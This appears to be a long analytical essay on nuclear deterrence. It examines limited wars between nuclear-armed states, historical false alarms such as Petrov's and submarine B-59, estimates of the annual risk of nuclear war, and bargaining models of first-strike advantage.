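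Some of the violence may also have taken a form that the older studies did not count. *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (Atwell and Logan, 2026) added a measure of indirect conflict and found it significantly more common between nuclear-armed states. During the Cold War, for example, the Soviet Union armed North Vietnam and the United States armed the Afghan resistance.

On Snyder's account, limited war is tempting because nuclear war is unlikely. The political scientist S. Paul Kapur gave nearly the opposite reason in *India & Pakistan's Unstable Peace* (2005). He argued that Pakistan took risks over Kashmir because escalation was a real danger, which discouraged India from responding with its stronger army. Both theories predict small clashes, so counting clashes cannot distinguish between them.

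Christopher Clary, a political scientist who studies South Asia, counts three serious and deadly conflicts directly between nuclear-armed states: the Sino-Soviet clashes of 1969, the Kargil War and the India-Pakistan conflict of May 2025. His list leaves out the air battles between Soviet and American pilots over Korea.

### The Sino-Soviet clashes of 1969

On 2 March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a small disputed island in the Ussuri River, and killed about 30 of them. In a larger battle on 15 March, Soviet forces used tanks and heavy rocket fire. Around 60 Soviet soldiers died that month, while estimates of the Chinese dead range from a few dozen to several hundred. More clashes followed over the summer, but the fighting was too brief and local to count as a great-power war.

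China had tested its first bomb less than five years earlier and had no missile that could reach Moscow. It still attacked a state with an overwhelming nuclear advantage, probably because Mao did not believe that Moscow would use nuclear weapons over a border incident. Soviet officials then tried to change his mind. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear facilities, and other governments received similar hints.

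The threats seem to have worked. China had refused to negotiate in the spring, but its premier, Zhou Enlai, met the Soviet premier at Beijing airport in September. Most of the Chinese leadership left the capital in October for fear of a surprise attack, and formal border talks opened a few days later. The Soviet Union's reasons for not attacking are less clear. A few Chinese bombs might have survived a strike, but Soviet leaders also had to consider American disapproval and a long conventional war against the world's most populous country.

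The case fits the paradox only loosely. China could hardly have felt protected by a stable nuclear balance when its arsenal was so vulnerable. Bailo and Goldsmith note that conflict between the two countries rose after both had the bomb, but within two decades it subsided to levels not markedly different from those before 1949. According to Good Authority, a website where political scientists write about current affairs, China's foreign policy arguably became less disruptive after it acquired the bomb.

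### Kargil, 1999

In early 1999, less than a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistan secretly moved soldiers into mountain posts near Kargil, on India's side of the Line of Control that divides Kashmir. India discovered them in May and spent weeks recapturing the heights. CISAC's *Conditional restraint* describes the fighting as sometimes hand-to-hand. More than 1,000 people died. India used its air force but kept its aircraft and troops on its side of the line. Pakistan withdrew in July under heavy American pressure.

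Scholars disagree about nearly every step of the explanation. Kargil is the standard example of nuclear weapons making a state bolder, but War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan* rejects that reading. Scholars disagree just as much about why India showed restraint. Gerchicoff attributes the absence of a full-scale war to nuclear deterrence, while *Conditional restraint* denies that Kargil is a case of nuclear deterrence.

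Bailo and Goldsmith describe how two experts drew opposite conclusions from India's decision not to cross the Line of Control in the 1999 Kargil war. Kapur cites V. P. Malik, then India's army chief, who said that India held back mainly out of concern for world opinion. Sumit Ganguly argues that a government facing an angry public and an election would not have let foreign opinion stop it, so Pakistan's nuclear weapons must have been the cause. Ganguly admits that this is an inference and that he has no incontrovertible public statement to support it. Malik's account is direct testimony, but a general has little reason to say that an enemy's nuclear weapons intimidated his government.

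### India and Pakistan, May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 tourists in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and attacked 15 days later. Clary's *Four Days in May* (Stimson Center, 2025) reconstructs the fighting and warns that both governments made claims nobody has been able to confirm.

| Date | What India struck | What Pakistan struck |
|---|---|---|
| 7 May | Nine sites it linked to militant groups, with no military targets among them | Indian aircraft, probably shooting down several and perhaps four |
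| 7–9 May | Air-defence sites in several parts of Pakistan, including Lahore | Targets across northern and western India, in waves of drones that did little damage |
| 9–10 May | At least 11 military sites, mostly air bases | Indian air bases, with larger drones and short-range ballistic missiles that did little visible damage |

Fewer than 200 people died, and artillery fire across the Line of Control, which continued throughout, may have caused most of the deaths. Both sides tried to keep the fighting limited, but they did not always see each other's moves that way. For instance, Pakistan publicly denied its first drone raids, so many Pakistanis saw India's response as fresh aggression.

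The most dangerous target was probably Nur Khan, an air base near the capital and just over a mile from the headquarters that handles Pakistan's nuclear planning. Clary finds no good evidence that India attacked any nuclear site. But he told reporters that Pakistan may have seen the strike as more dangerous than India intended, according to a story carried by BusinessWorld. A few hours later Pakistan announced a meeting of the body that controls its nuclear weapons. Within three hours of that announcement, its defence minister said none was planned.

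American officials had become alarmed before that night's attacks. On 9 May, after receiving new intelligence, Vice President Vance called India's prime minister to warn of a dramatic escalation. Secretary of State Rubio then spoke to Pakistan's army chief, who apparently agreed to seek a ceasefire. The two countries' heads of military operations agreed the ceasefire over their hotline at 3.30 pm on 10 May. India denies that the United States mediated. Clary thinks that Indian military pressure and American persuasion both influenced Pakistan, and that India decided further strikes were not worth the danger.

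Nuclear weapons did not prevent the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, but they may have helped to end it. BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026) attributes the easing of such crises to a shared fear of nuclear war. That fear gives each side some confidence that the other will neither force a humiliating defeat on it nor use nuclear weapons. It also leads outside powers to intervene quickly.

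The Stimson Center's *Five Key Concepts to Understand the India-Pakistan Crisis* treats the conflict as evidence for the paradox, because both governments seem to believe that their crises will not become nuclear. India's responses to terrorism have grown bolder. India sent raiders across the Line of Control in 2016, bombed a site in undisputed Pakistani territory in 2019 and attacked air bases across the country in 2025. This trend fits poorly with Kapur's account, in which the danger of escalation holds India back. But both sides used weapons in 2025 that they lacked in 2019, and India may have struck deeper partly because it no longer had to send pilots across the border.

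### Attacks by states without nuclear weapons

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973, when Israel was widely thought to have nuclear weapons, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in April 1982. In both cases the attackers wanted limited territory. Egypt and Syria wanted to recover land that Israel had occupied since 1967, and the Falklands lie about 13,000 kilometres from Britain. A nuclear response would have been out of proportion to the loss, so the attackers could reasonably expect that there would be none. Britain retook the islands with conventional forces.

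*Tempting fate* (Avey, 2019) finds that weaker states which confront a nuclear-armed opponent generally try to avoid provoking a nuclear strike. They limit the fighting and count on the political damage from using nuclear weapons to discourage their opponent from doing so. Deterrence did not prevent these attacks, but it may have influenced how far the attackers planned to go.

Ukraine's strike on Russian bombers in June 2025 went further, because it destroyed part of a nuclear arsenal. Ukrainian agents hid short-range drones in cargo trucks, parked the trucks near air bases as far away as the Chinese border and launched the drones remotely through Russia's mobile phone network. Ukraine said it had destroyed at least ten bombers and hit 41 aircraft in total, while Kristensen and Korda's published estimates imply that Russia lost about seven bombers. Russia had said in 2024 that an attack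 on its strategic forces could bring a nuclear response, but it responded to this one by firing about 400 drones and 40 missiles at Kyiv.

The drones did not reach Russia's missile submarines or land-based missiles, so the attack barely affected its ability to retaliate against the United States. This makes Russia's restraint easier to understand. The same raid by a nuclear-armed rival might have looked like the start of a first strike meant to disarm Russia.

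### Has deterrence been defeated?

Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, uses the raid as her main example in *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence*, a 2026 essay in Foreign Affairs. She argues that attackers have learned to call the bluff of nuclear-armed states. Besides Ukraine, she cites the Hamas attack of October 2023, the missiles Iran aimed in March 2026 at the Israeli reactor that makes plutonium, and the conflict between India and Pakistan. In each case, the possibility of nuclear retaliation did not prevent the attack.

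She concludes from this that the threat of punishment is becoming less effective and that denial will matter more. She argues that governments should spend less on modernising their missiles and bombers and more on protecting the bases that house them. They should also promise not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, as India and Pakistan already do, exchanging lists of protected sites every New Year's Day. In her view, countries considering building the bomb should reconsider, because it would not protect them from conventional attack.

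The examples show that nuclear weapons protect poorly against limited attacks, but not that this protection has weakened. Egypt, Syria and Argentina attacked nuclear-armed states decades ago. Drones and accurate missiles now let a weaker state reach targets deep inside a stronger one, so it can attempt attacks that were once impossible, though they are still risky. Ukraine was also a special case, because Russia had already invaded it and had few conventional threats left to make.

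The essay's evidence also consists only of attacks that happened. Attacks that governments abandoned out of fear would not appear in it, so the list could grow even while deterrence was preventing most of the attacks it is meant to prevent. Gottemoeller accepts that deterrence still works between Russia and NATO. Her advice about defending bases is sensible even if deterrence has not weakened. Her advice against building the bomb is less convincing, because most states that want one fear invasion more than drone attacks.

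### What Russia's nuclear threats achieved

Russia made nuclear threats from the first day of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, when President Putin warned outsiders that interfering would bring consequences they had never seen. NATO did not send troops or enforce a no-fly zone, and President Biden said a direct clash with Russia would be World War III. The United States and its allies increased their military aid in small steps, and the United States did not let Ukraine fire American long-range missiles into Russia until November 2024.

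The threats did not stop the aid, though, or make Ukraine surrender any territory. Ukraine recaptured large areas in the autumn of 2022 and occupied part of Russia's Kursk region in August 2024. According to Gottemoeller, Putin apparently came close to using tactical nuclear weapons in 2022 to prevent a rout of his troops. She thinks his military advisers dissuaded him, along with pressure from China, India and probably Washington.

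The effect of the threats themselves is hard to judge, because NATO governments would have been reluctant to fight a state with thousands of warheads even if Putin had never mentioned them. The threats probably mattered most in delaying deliveries of particular weapons to Ukraine, and their effect seems to have worn off as Ukraine and its allies crossed one declared limit after another without a nuclear response.

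Deterrence also worked against Russia, which attacked arms shipments once they were inside Ukraine but avoided the bases in Poland and Romania through which they passed. Chyba (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence After Ukraine Review*, calls the invasion a failure of deterrence by the United States, NATO and Ukraine, though perhaps an unavoidable one. He counts it as a success that Russia has not conquered Ukraine and that no one has used nuclear weapons.

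### Other explanations of the long peace

Trade makes war more expensive, since countries at war usually stop trading with each other. The political scientists Bruce Russett and John Oneal estimated in 2003 that raising two countries' economic interdependence from the 10th to the 90th percentile reduces their risk of a deadly dispute by 32 per cent. If the annual risk of great-power war were 2 per cent, the chance of 81 years without one would be 19 per cent. If trade cut that annual risk by 32 per cent, to 1.36 per cent, the chance would rise to about 33 per cent. The annual risk would have to fall by about 57 per cent to make 81 years without a great-power war more likely than not.

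Trade is an especially poor explanation for the absence of war between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War, because the two countries traded very little. World trade had also reached a record level just before the First World War. Trade may better explain the peace between the United States and China since the 1980s. Russett and Oneal estimated that growth in trade between these two countries had reduced their risk of conflict by 27 per cent.

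International institutions give governments a place to bargain and make it easier to organise peacekeeping. Russett and Oneal found that countries that belong to more of the same organisations fight each other less, but this effect is smaller than the effect of trade or democracy. The most important institution, the United Nations Security Council, can do little to restrain the great powers because each has a veto.

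The evidence that democracy prevents war is stronger, since democracies have hardly ever fought each other. Democracy helps explain why France and Germany have not fought since 1945, but not why the United States did not fight the Soviet Union, or has not fought Russia or China since the Soviet Union collapsed, because none of the three has been a stable democracy.

The political scientist John Mueller argued in the late 1980s that nuclear weapons were essentially irrelevant to preventing another world war. He thought people in developed countries had come to reject major war as they had rejected duelling and slavery, and that the memory of two world wars would have been enough to prevent a third. He wrote that a jump from a fiftieth-floor window is more frightening than one from the fifth floor, but a person who is reasonably content with life will not make either. Jervis's account of what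 made nuclear weapons different was a reply to Mueller. Some leaders have chosen major war even with a recent one in memory. Hitler started the Second World War 21 years after the end of the First, and he expected to win it. A leader who hopes for a quick conventional victory can persuade himself that the losses will be bearable, but it is much harder to believe that about a nuclear war.

*Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* points out that NATO and the Warsaw Pact spent enormous sums every year of the Cold War preparing for a conventional attack in Europe. Their governments were therefore not relying on changed attitudes or nuclear weapons alone. The armies may have prevented a war on their own by making a quick victory unlikely. Luck must also explain part of the peace, since a peace this long could have happened by chance even if the risk of war had stayed at its old level, and the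 Cuban missile crisis nearly led to war.

Trade and democracy therefore don't explain why the United States and the Soviet Union avoided war with each other, and institutions explain little. The remaining explanations are nuclear weapons, conventional armies, the memory of the world wars, distance and luck, which are hard to separate because all were present at the same time. Russia's conduct since 2022 helps a little. Its government started the largest war in Europe since 1945, so neither changed attitudes to war nor the expected losses from conventional fighting stopped it from attacking Ukraine. Yet it has not attacked the NATO members that arm Ukraine, some of which have much smaller armies than Ukraine does. It probably fears war with the whole alliance, but nuclear weapons may not be the only reason, since NATO's combined conventional forces are also far stronger than Russia's.

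## False alarms, accidents and the chance that deterrence fails

Deterrence works by persuading leaders not to attack. It gives less protection when a submarine captain, a radar crew or a president starts a war by wrongly believing that war has already begun. No such mistake has led to a nuclear launch, but several are famous as near misses. How close each one came depends largely on what else would have had to go wrong before anyone fired.

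### Cuba and submarine B-59

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy announced a naval blockade on 22 October, and Khrushchev agreed six days later to withdraw the missiles. Kennedy later estimated the chance of war at between one in three and even. The Soviet force in Cuba also had nearly 100 tactical nuclear warheads that American invasion planners did not know about, so an invasion was probably the most likely route to nuclear use.

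The best-known near miss of the crisis involved the Soviet submarine B-59, which American ships and aircraft were hunting in the Atlantic on 27 October. The Americans did not know that it carried a torpedo with a 15-kiloton nuclear warhead. In the usual telling, explosive charges dropped by the Americans convinced the captain, Valentin Savitsky, that war had started, and he wanted to fire the torpedo, but a senior officer, Vasily Arkhipov, refused to consent. When the story became widely known in 2002, the director of the National Security Archive told reporters that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*.

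That account rests mainly on the memory of Vadim Orlov, who led a radio-intercept team on board. Drent (2003), in *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea*, notes that Savitsky was dead by then and that neither of the two books he reviews used Arkhipov as a source. In Orlov's version, Savitsky lost his temper while the submarine was still under water and brought it to the surface after talking to Arkhipov.

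The National Security Archive (2022), a research institute in Washington, places the critical moment later, after B-59 had surfaced at night to charge its batteries. American aircraft flew low overhead, shining searchlights and firing guns. Savitsky ordered an emergency dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the ladder. Arkhipov, still on the conning tower, saw that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him down. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. This version also has weaknesses, since the men who confirmed it did not see the exchange and Arkhipov's only public account does not mention a nuclear order.

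At least three steps remained before a launch: the order had to reach the torpedo crew, the crew had to obey it, and the submarine had to aim and fire. Drent reports that the rules reserved the nuclear torpedo for a special order from the defence minister, though his sources conflict. Moscow could hardly have enforced such rules on a crew it struggled to reach by radio. After a launch, Kennedy would have had to decide how to respond to the loss of some warships. B-59 was therefore some way from causing a general nuclear war, but everyone who could have prevented the first explosion was aboard the submarine.

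### False attacks on American screens

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) collects data from the satellites and radars that watch for missiles. When they detect something, American command posts confer by telephone. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, describes the system as it worked in 1980 in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023):

| Type of conference | Who takes part | How often |
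|---|---|---|
| Missile Display Conference | Duty officers | 1,500–2,000 times a year, with fewer than 100 events judged a possible threat to North America |
| Threat Assessment Conference | Senior officers, up to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Rarely, but at least three times between October 1979 and June 1980 |
| Missile Attack Conference | The president as well | Never before 1980, and probably never since |

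On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a massive Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. Ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not on board. Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a White House memorandum, forwarded the explanation that Defense Secretary Harold Brown gave President Carter. Within a minute, officers at other command posts saw that the satellites and radars were detecting nothing. A Threat Assessment Conference dismissed the warning in under six minutes. An American launch would have required a Missile Attack Conference, a presidential order and crews to carry it out.

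The Union of Concerned Scientists says that missile crews were on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft that day, but Brown wrote in his memo that no nuclear forces went on higher alert. Many accounts also blame a technician who loaded a training tape by mistake. But according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), test software somehow sent a simulated attack to the live display, and NORAD could not reproduce the fault.

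The same briefing repeats the most alarming story about that day, though Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. An aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 2,200 incoming missiles. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when the aide rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The June date is more likely, because the November alarm came in mid-morning in Washington.

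In June 1980 a faulty chip costing less than 50 cents inserted the digit 2 into messages that should have reported zero missiles. Displays at the bomber command showed two missiles, then 200, then 2,020. Bomber crews started their engines within about two minutes. NORAD reported a minute later that its sensors had detected nothing, yet the alert lasted 33 minutes. An officer at the Pentagon called a Threat Assessment Conference even though every command post was reportedly already convinced the data were wrong. Three days later the fault returned, and the crews started their engines again.

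If Brzezinski's story is accurate, this alarm was one call away from reaching the president. Podvig's timeline makes it hard to see why the warning got that far. He concludes that keeping a human in the loop guarantees little under procedures designed on the assumption that an attack could come at any minute.

### Petrov's alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a Soviet early-warning bunker south of Moscow when a new satellite system reported an American missile launch, and soon four more. Petrov reasoned that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles and told his superiors that the alarm was false.

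Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, suggest that the satellite had detected sunlight. Near the autumn equinox, the sun, the satellite and clouds above a missile base in Montana were aligned so that the clouds reflected sunlight towards the satellite. The next year, the Soviet Union apparently added a satellite with a different viewing angle.

Petrov could not have launched anything, though he is famous as the man who prevented a nuclear war. The command posts of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff were above his unit, and the political leadership was above them. Even if all of them had believed the warning, Soviet procedure at the time was to prepare the forces to retaliate and wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. A launch was therefore at least five steps away. Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn’t*, adds that the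 General Staff accepted Petrov's judgement at once. Forden and colleagues are more worried, because they consider it unclear who had authority to launch, and the warnings may have gone to the General Staff automatically. Petrov still needed nerve to contradict a system whose designers were proud that computers made its assessments.

### Able Archer 83

Six weeks later NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. According to a widely repeated account, Soviet leaders feared the exercise was cover for a real attack and came close to striking first. Much of the evidence came from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain. A 1990 American intelligence review also concluded that the fear was genuine.

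Miles, a historian, searched Warsaw Pact archives and found no evidence that Soviet leaders considered a pre-emptive strike. East German officers knew the exercise's script in advance and did not take it as a sign that NATO meant to attack. The computer project meant to detect preparations for an attack was still in development, and its list of 292 indicators was not final until 1986. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's top decision-making body, had to be involved in a pre-emptive strike, and its meetings on 15 and 24 November dealt mainly with domestic business.

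Some evidence points the other way. The National Security Archive (2018) published a 1981 speech in which Yuri Andropov, who led the Soviet Union by 1983, made detecting preparations for a nuclear strike the KGB's main objective. *End of Tour Report Addendum* (Perroots, 1989) describes an intelligence report that the Soviet 4th Air Army, based in Poland, had made "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". Leonard Perroots, who ran intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, had advised against raising the American alert level in response to the Soviet activity. He later wrote that he was unsure what he would have advised if he had known everything.

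On present evidence, Soviet leaders never came to believe that an attack was coming, which would have been the first step towards a launch. But the aircraft crews may have been nearly ready, in which case the last steps would have been quick. The National Security Archive's *Able Archer War Scare “Potentially Disastrous”* (2021) stresses what might have happened if American forces had begun their own precautionary preparations. Each side could then have seen the other preparing and grown more suspicious, in the cycle that Schelling described.

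### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from Andøya, in northern Norway, to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators saw what looked like a missile from an American submarine. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached them. The alarm reached President Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within minutes Russian officers could see that the rocket was heading away from their country.

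This may have been the closest case in terms of formal steps, since Yeltsin needed only to give an order and his forces to carry it out. But the warning was weak, because it involved a single rocket at a time of fairly good relations, when an American attack made little sense. Some analysts also suspect that Yeltsin, who was under pressure over the war in Chechnya, exaggerated how serious the incident was. To judge the danger, we therefore need to consider how likely each remaining step was, as well as how many remained.

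### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that nuclear forces are prone to accidents that good management cannot eliminate. He built on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents, which runs as follows:

1. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot easily follow.
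2. In a tightly coupled system, one failure quickly causes another, leaving little time to step in.
3. A system with both properties will eventually have a serious accident, even if its staff are competent.
4. Backups may not prevent it, because they add complexity, can hide faults and may encourage people to take more risks.

Sagan added that military organisations have reasons to hide or play down their failures, so they learn less from them than they could.

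His cases from the Cuban missile crisis show how a safeguard can cause trouble. On the night of 25 October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off sabotage alarms across the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring triggered the wrong alarm, which ordered nuclear-armed fighters into the air. The pilots were preparing to take off when an officer drove towards them flashing his headlights to stop them. The fault of June 1980 fits the theory too, because the faulty chip corrupted messages about missile numbers that NORAD sent continuously to check that the circuits were working.

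According to the rival view, high-reliability theory, organisations can run dangerous technology safely if they put safety first, build in backups, train people well and learn from mistakes. Brown came close to this position in his memo on the 1979 alarm, where he told Carter that the system had caught its errors before they could cascade because sensors reported by separate paths and people could overrule computers.

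Separate sensors can give very strong protection against false alarms. Suppose that satellites and radars each show a false attack once a year, for ten minutes. If the faults are unrelated, the two false alarms will overlap about once in 26,000 years. But they could overlap far more often if the faults have a common cause, such as a shared computer or a cyberattack. A crisis could also make officers more willing to believe a single warning.

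The record supports Sagan's claim that false alarms will keep happening and Brown's claim that officers can catch them. It provides much less evidence about how well the safeguards would work in a crisis, because the American alarms of 1979 and 1980 all came when no Soviet attack seemed likely. Sagan argued that similar errors could have been more dangerous if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or severe political tension.

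### Luck and prudence

*Too Close for Comfort* (2014), by Patricia Lewis and colleagues at Chatham House, a London think tank, reviewed 13 cases of near nuclear use between 1962 and 2002. It concluded that the risk had been higher than most people realised, and that individuals had sometimes prevented disaster by disregarding procedure. Benoît Pelopidas, one of its contributors, later argued that officials and scholars mistake luck for control. He counts a good outcome as luck when it depended on something nobody controlled. The blocked ladder on B-59 is a clear example, if the story is true.

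The French analyst Bruno Tertrais reviewed 37 crises and technical incidents in 2017 and reached almost the opposite conclusion. He argued that few, if any, of them came near nuclear war, and he credited prudent leaders and safeguards that worked.

The two sides partly disagree about what counts as luck. Tertrais can count Petrov's judgement as a safeguard, since the Soviet Union put an officer in the bunker to check the computer. For Lewis and colleagues, it matters that another officer might have passed the warning on. Who was on duty probably mattered little in Petrov's case, because others would have checked the alarm after him. Arkhipov's case is better evidence of luck, because he was chief of staff for a group of four submarines and could have been on any of them.

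Tertrais seems right about most of the false alarms, but the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is a serious exception. New evidence has made that crisis look more dangerous than it did at the time, and the submarine commanders kept the B-59 incident secret for almost 40 years. Archives have also cast doubt on the story that Soviet leaders were close to a pre-emptive strike in 1983.

### Estimating a risk from no events

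No nuclear war has happened in the 77 years since the first Soviet test. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to turn this record into a probability. After n years without an event, the rule puts the chance of one in the next year at 1/(n + 2), which here is 1/79, or about 1.3 per cent.

The record also puts an upper limit on the plausible risk. If the risk had been about 3.8 per cent a year, the chance of 77 quiet years would have been 5 per cent. The common shortcut of dividing three by the number of years gives 3.9 per cent. The record sets no lower limit, because we would also expect 77 quiet years if the risk were one in a million a year.

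Laplace's rule depends heavily on its starting assumption that every annual risk from 0 to 100 per cent is equally plausible before any evidence comes in. Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to very low and very high risks, and it halves the estimate to 0.6 per cent. The data are only weak evidence about the annual risk. Seventy-seven quiet years have a probability of 93 per cent if that risk is 0.1 per cent and 46 per cent if it is 1 per cent, a ratio of only two to one in favour of the lower figure.

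### What survivors can infer

The absence of nuclear war so far may be weaker evidence of low risk than it seems, because only survivors can study the record. If a nuclear war would have killed everyone, historians would always find a record without one, however high the risk had been. Some philosophers conclude that survivors can learn nothing about the risk from the years without nuclear war. Others reply that survival is itself evidence of low risk, since a safer world is more likely to have survivors.

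The effect is weaker if many people would survive. If a nuclear war halved the number of people who could later examine the record, 77 years without one would, on the first view, favour an annual risk of 0.1 per cent over 1 per cent by about 1.5 to one. For someone who ignores the problem, the ratio would be two to one.

The record of near misses is also skewed. It includes only incidents that ended without a nuclear war, so it cannot show how often similar incidents would lead to one. Secrecy hides some cases, and retelling makes others more dramatic.

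### Models and forecasts

Another approach is to divide the path to war into stages and estimate each one. In 2008 Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford, did this for crises like the one over Cuba:

1. He counted three events in 50 years that could have started such a crisis, or 6 per cent a year.
2. He assumed that a third of them would become full crises, which gives 2 per cent a year.
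3. He put the chance that a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon at 10 to 50 per cent.
4. He gave the same range for the chance that such use grows into full-scale war.

Multiplying the probabilities of the stages gives an annual risk of between 0.02 and 0.5 per cent. The method makes the assumptions visible, but most of the twenty-five-fold range comes from two numbers that Hellman had to guess. His estimate also leaves out other routes to war, such as a false alarm outside a crisis.

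In 2018, Seth Baum, Robert de Neufville and Anthony Barrett covered more routes to nuclear war, describing 14 scenarios and collecting 60 historical incidents that might have led to one. They gave no overall probability, which seems justified because the incidents show how often the early stages occur but provide little evidence about the last ones.

For its survey *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, how likely it was that a nuclear catastrophe would kill at least ten million people by 2045 (*Expert Forecasts of Nuclear Risk*). The median answer was 5 per cent among the experts and 1 per cent among the superforecasters, according to the Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*. Respondents thought tension between NATO and Russia was the most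 likely trigger. They considered a crisis communication system among several states the most promising remedy, and rated a promise never to use nuclear weapons first as less important.

The superforecasters have better records on short-term questions, while the experts know more about nuclear forces. Nobody has scored either group's forecasts on a question like this one, and the survey alone gives little reason to prefer one group's answer to the other's.

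### How small risks add up

As with great-power war, a constant risk of 1 per cent a year adds up to a 52 per cent chance by 2100, and a risk of 0.1 per cent a year adds up to 7 per cent. The table extends the other estimates in the same way, treating the survey's horizon as about 20 years. The estimates do not all refer to the same event, since the survey asked only about wars with at least ten million deaths.

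| Basis for the estimate | Annual risk | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest risk consistent with the record (95% bound) | 3.8% | 94% |
| Laplace's rule | 1.3% | 61% |
| Hellman, upper end | 0.5% | 31% |
| Experts in the survey | 0.26% | 17% |
| Superforecasters in the survey | 0.05% | 4% |
| Hellman, lower end | 0.02% | 1.5% |

The table's figure of 61 per cent for Laplace's rule is too high even if we accept the rule. It assumes that the annual risk stays at 1.3 per cent, but under the rule each further year of peace lowers that estimate, which reduces the chance by 2100 to 49 per cent.

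### Whether deterrence must fail eventually

Some critics of nuclear weapons argue that deterrence is bound to fail eventually. If the annual risk of war never drops below some fixed level, however small, the chance of avoiding war shrinks towards zero over time. But this can take a long time. At a risk of 1 per cent a year, the chance that war has broken out reaches one half after 69 years, and at 0.1 per cent a year it takes almost 700 years.

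Eventual nuclear war is no longer close to certain if the annual risk keeps falling fast enough. Suppose the risk is 1 per cent this year and falls by 2 per cent of its value each year, so that it halves about every 34 years. The chance of a nuclear war ever happening is then about 39 per cent. If the risk falls towards zero too slowly, war is still nearly certain. Abolishing nuclear weapons would also end the risk, provided that nobody rebuilt them.

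Better satellites and direct lines between governments have probably made some kinds of false alarm less dangerous. It is much less clear that the total risk has fallen, because there are now three large nuclear powers and no treaty limits their arsenals. A short dangerous period can also carry as much risk as a much longer, safer one. If the risk of war is 3 per cent a year, the chance of war within ten years is 26 per cent, about the same as over 300 years at 0.1 per cent a year.

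## What makes a new weapon raise or lower the incentive to attack

A false alarm is most dangerous when a government believes that firing first would help it. Weapons differ greatly in how much firing first helps, and two properties matter. The offence-defence balance is how much easier or harder it is to attack successfully than to defend with the technology of the time. A first-mover advantage is how much better a state does by attacking first than by being attacked first.

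Weapons that favor attack over defense often also reward striking first, but not always. Missiles on submarines make cities easy to destroy and almost impossible to defend, yet firing them first gains little if the other side's submarines will survive. An air force may defend its country well once its aircraft are flying, but a first strike can destroy most of them on the ground in one morning, as Israel's did to Egypt's in June 1967.

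### When no bargain can hold

Fearon compares states with a large first-mover advantage to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace. The prospect of meeting again usually helps people cooperate, but it doesn't help here, because a gunslinger who is killed can't respond later.

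In this version of the bargaining model, the prize is still worth 1 and war does damage of a to state A and b to state B, but A wins with probability f if it strikes first and with probability s if B does.

1. Attacking is worth f − a to A, so A keeps the peace only if its share of the prize is at least that large.
2. B wins with probability 1 − s if it strikes first, so it keeps the peace only if its share is at least 1 − s − b.
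3. The prize is large enough to satisfy both only if f − s is no larger than a + b.

A peaceful bargain is therefore possible only if striking first raises a side's chance of winning by no more than the two sides' combined costs of war.

If two states dispute a prize worth 1, A's chance of winning a war might be 0.7 if it strikes first and 0.4 if B does. If war does 0.1 of damage to each side, attacking first is worth 0.6 to A and 0.5 to B, and each needs at least that share of the prize to prefer peace. Those shares add up to 1.1, so no division stops both from wanting to attack, even though war would destroy 0.2 of the value between them. If war does 1 of damage to each side, attacking first is worth −0.3 to A and −0.4 to B, so any division leaves both preferring peace. Striking first rather than second can't raise a side's chance of winning by more than 1, so some peaceful division always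 exists once the combined damage exceeds the value of the prize.

This shows why second-strike capability helps to keep the peace and how a new weapon could undo it. The losses that matter are those a state suffers when it attacks first. If each side could reduce its own loss from 1 to 0.1 by disarming the other, the bargain would disappear again, even though the victim would suffer as much as before.

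Powell treats a first-strike advantage as one kind of large, rapid shift in power. For example, if a state waits, its chance of winning could fall from 0.7 to 0.4 overnight.

### What an offensive advantage can mean

People who say that a weapon favours the offence may mean that it improves the attacker's odds, but they may also mean that attacking takes fewer resources than defending. Fearon shows that this narrows the range of possible bargains but always leaves some. Or people may mean that the weapon makes battles more decisive, so that total victory and total defeat are both more likely and stalemate is less likely. Such a weapon can make war less likely, because a state that cares most about survival will not want to risk total defeat.

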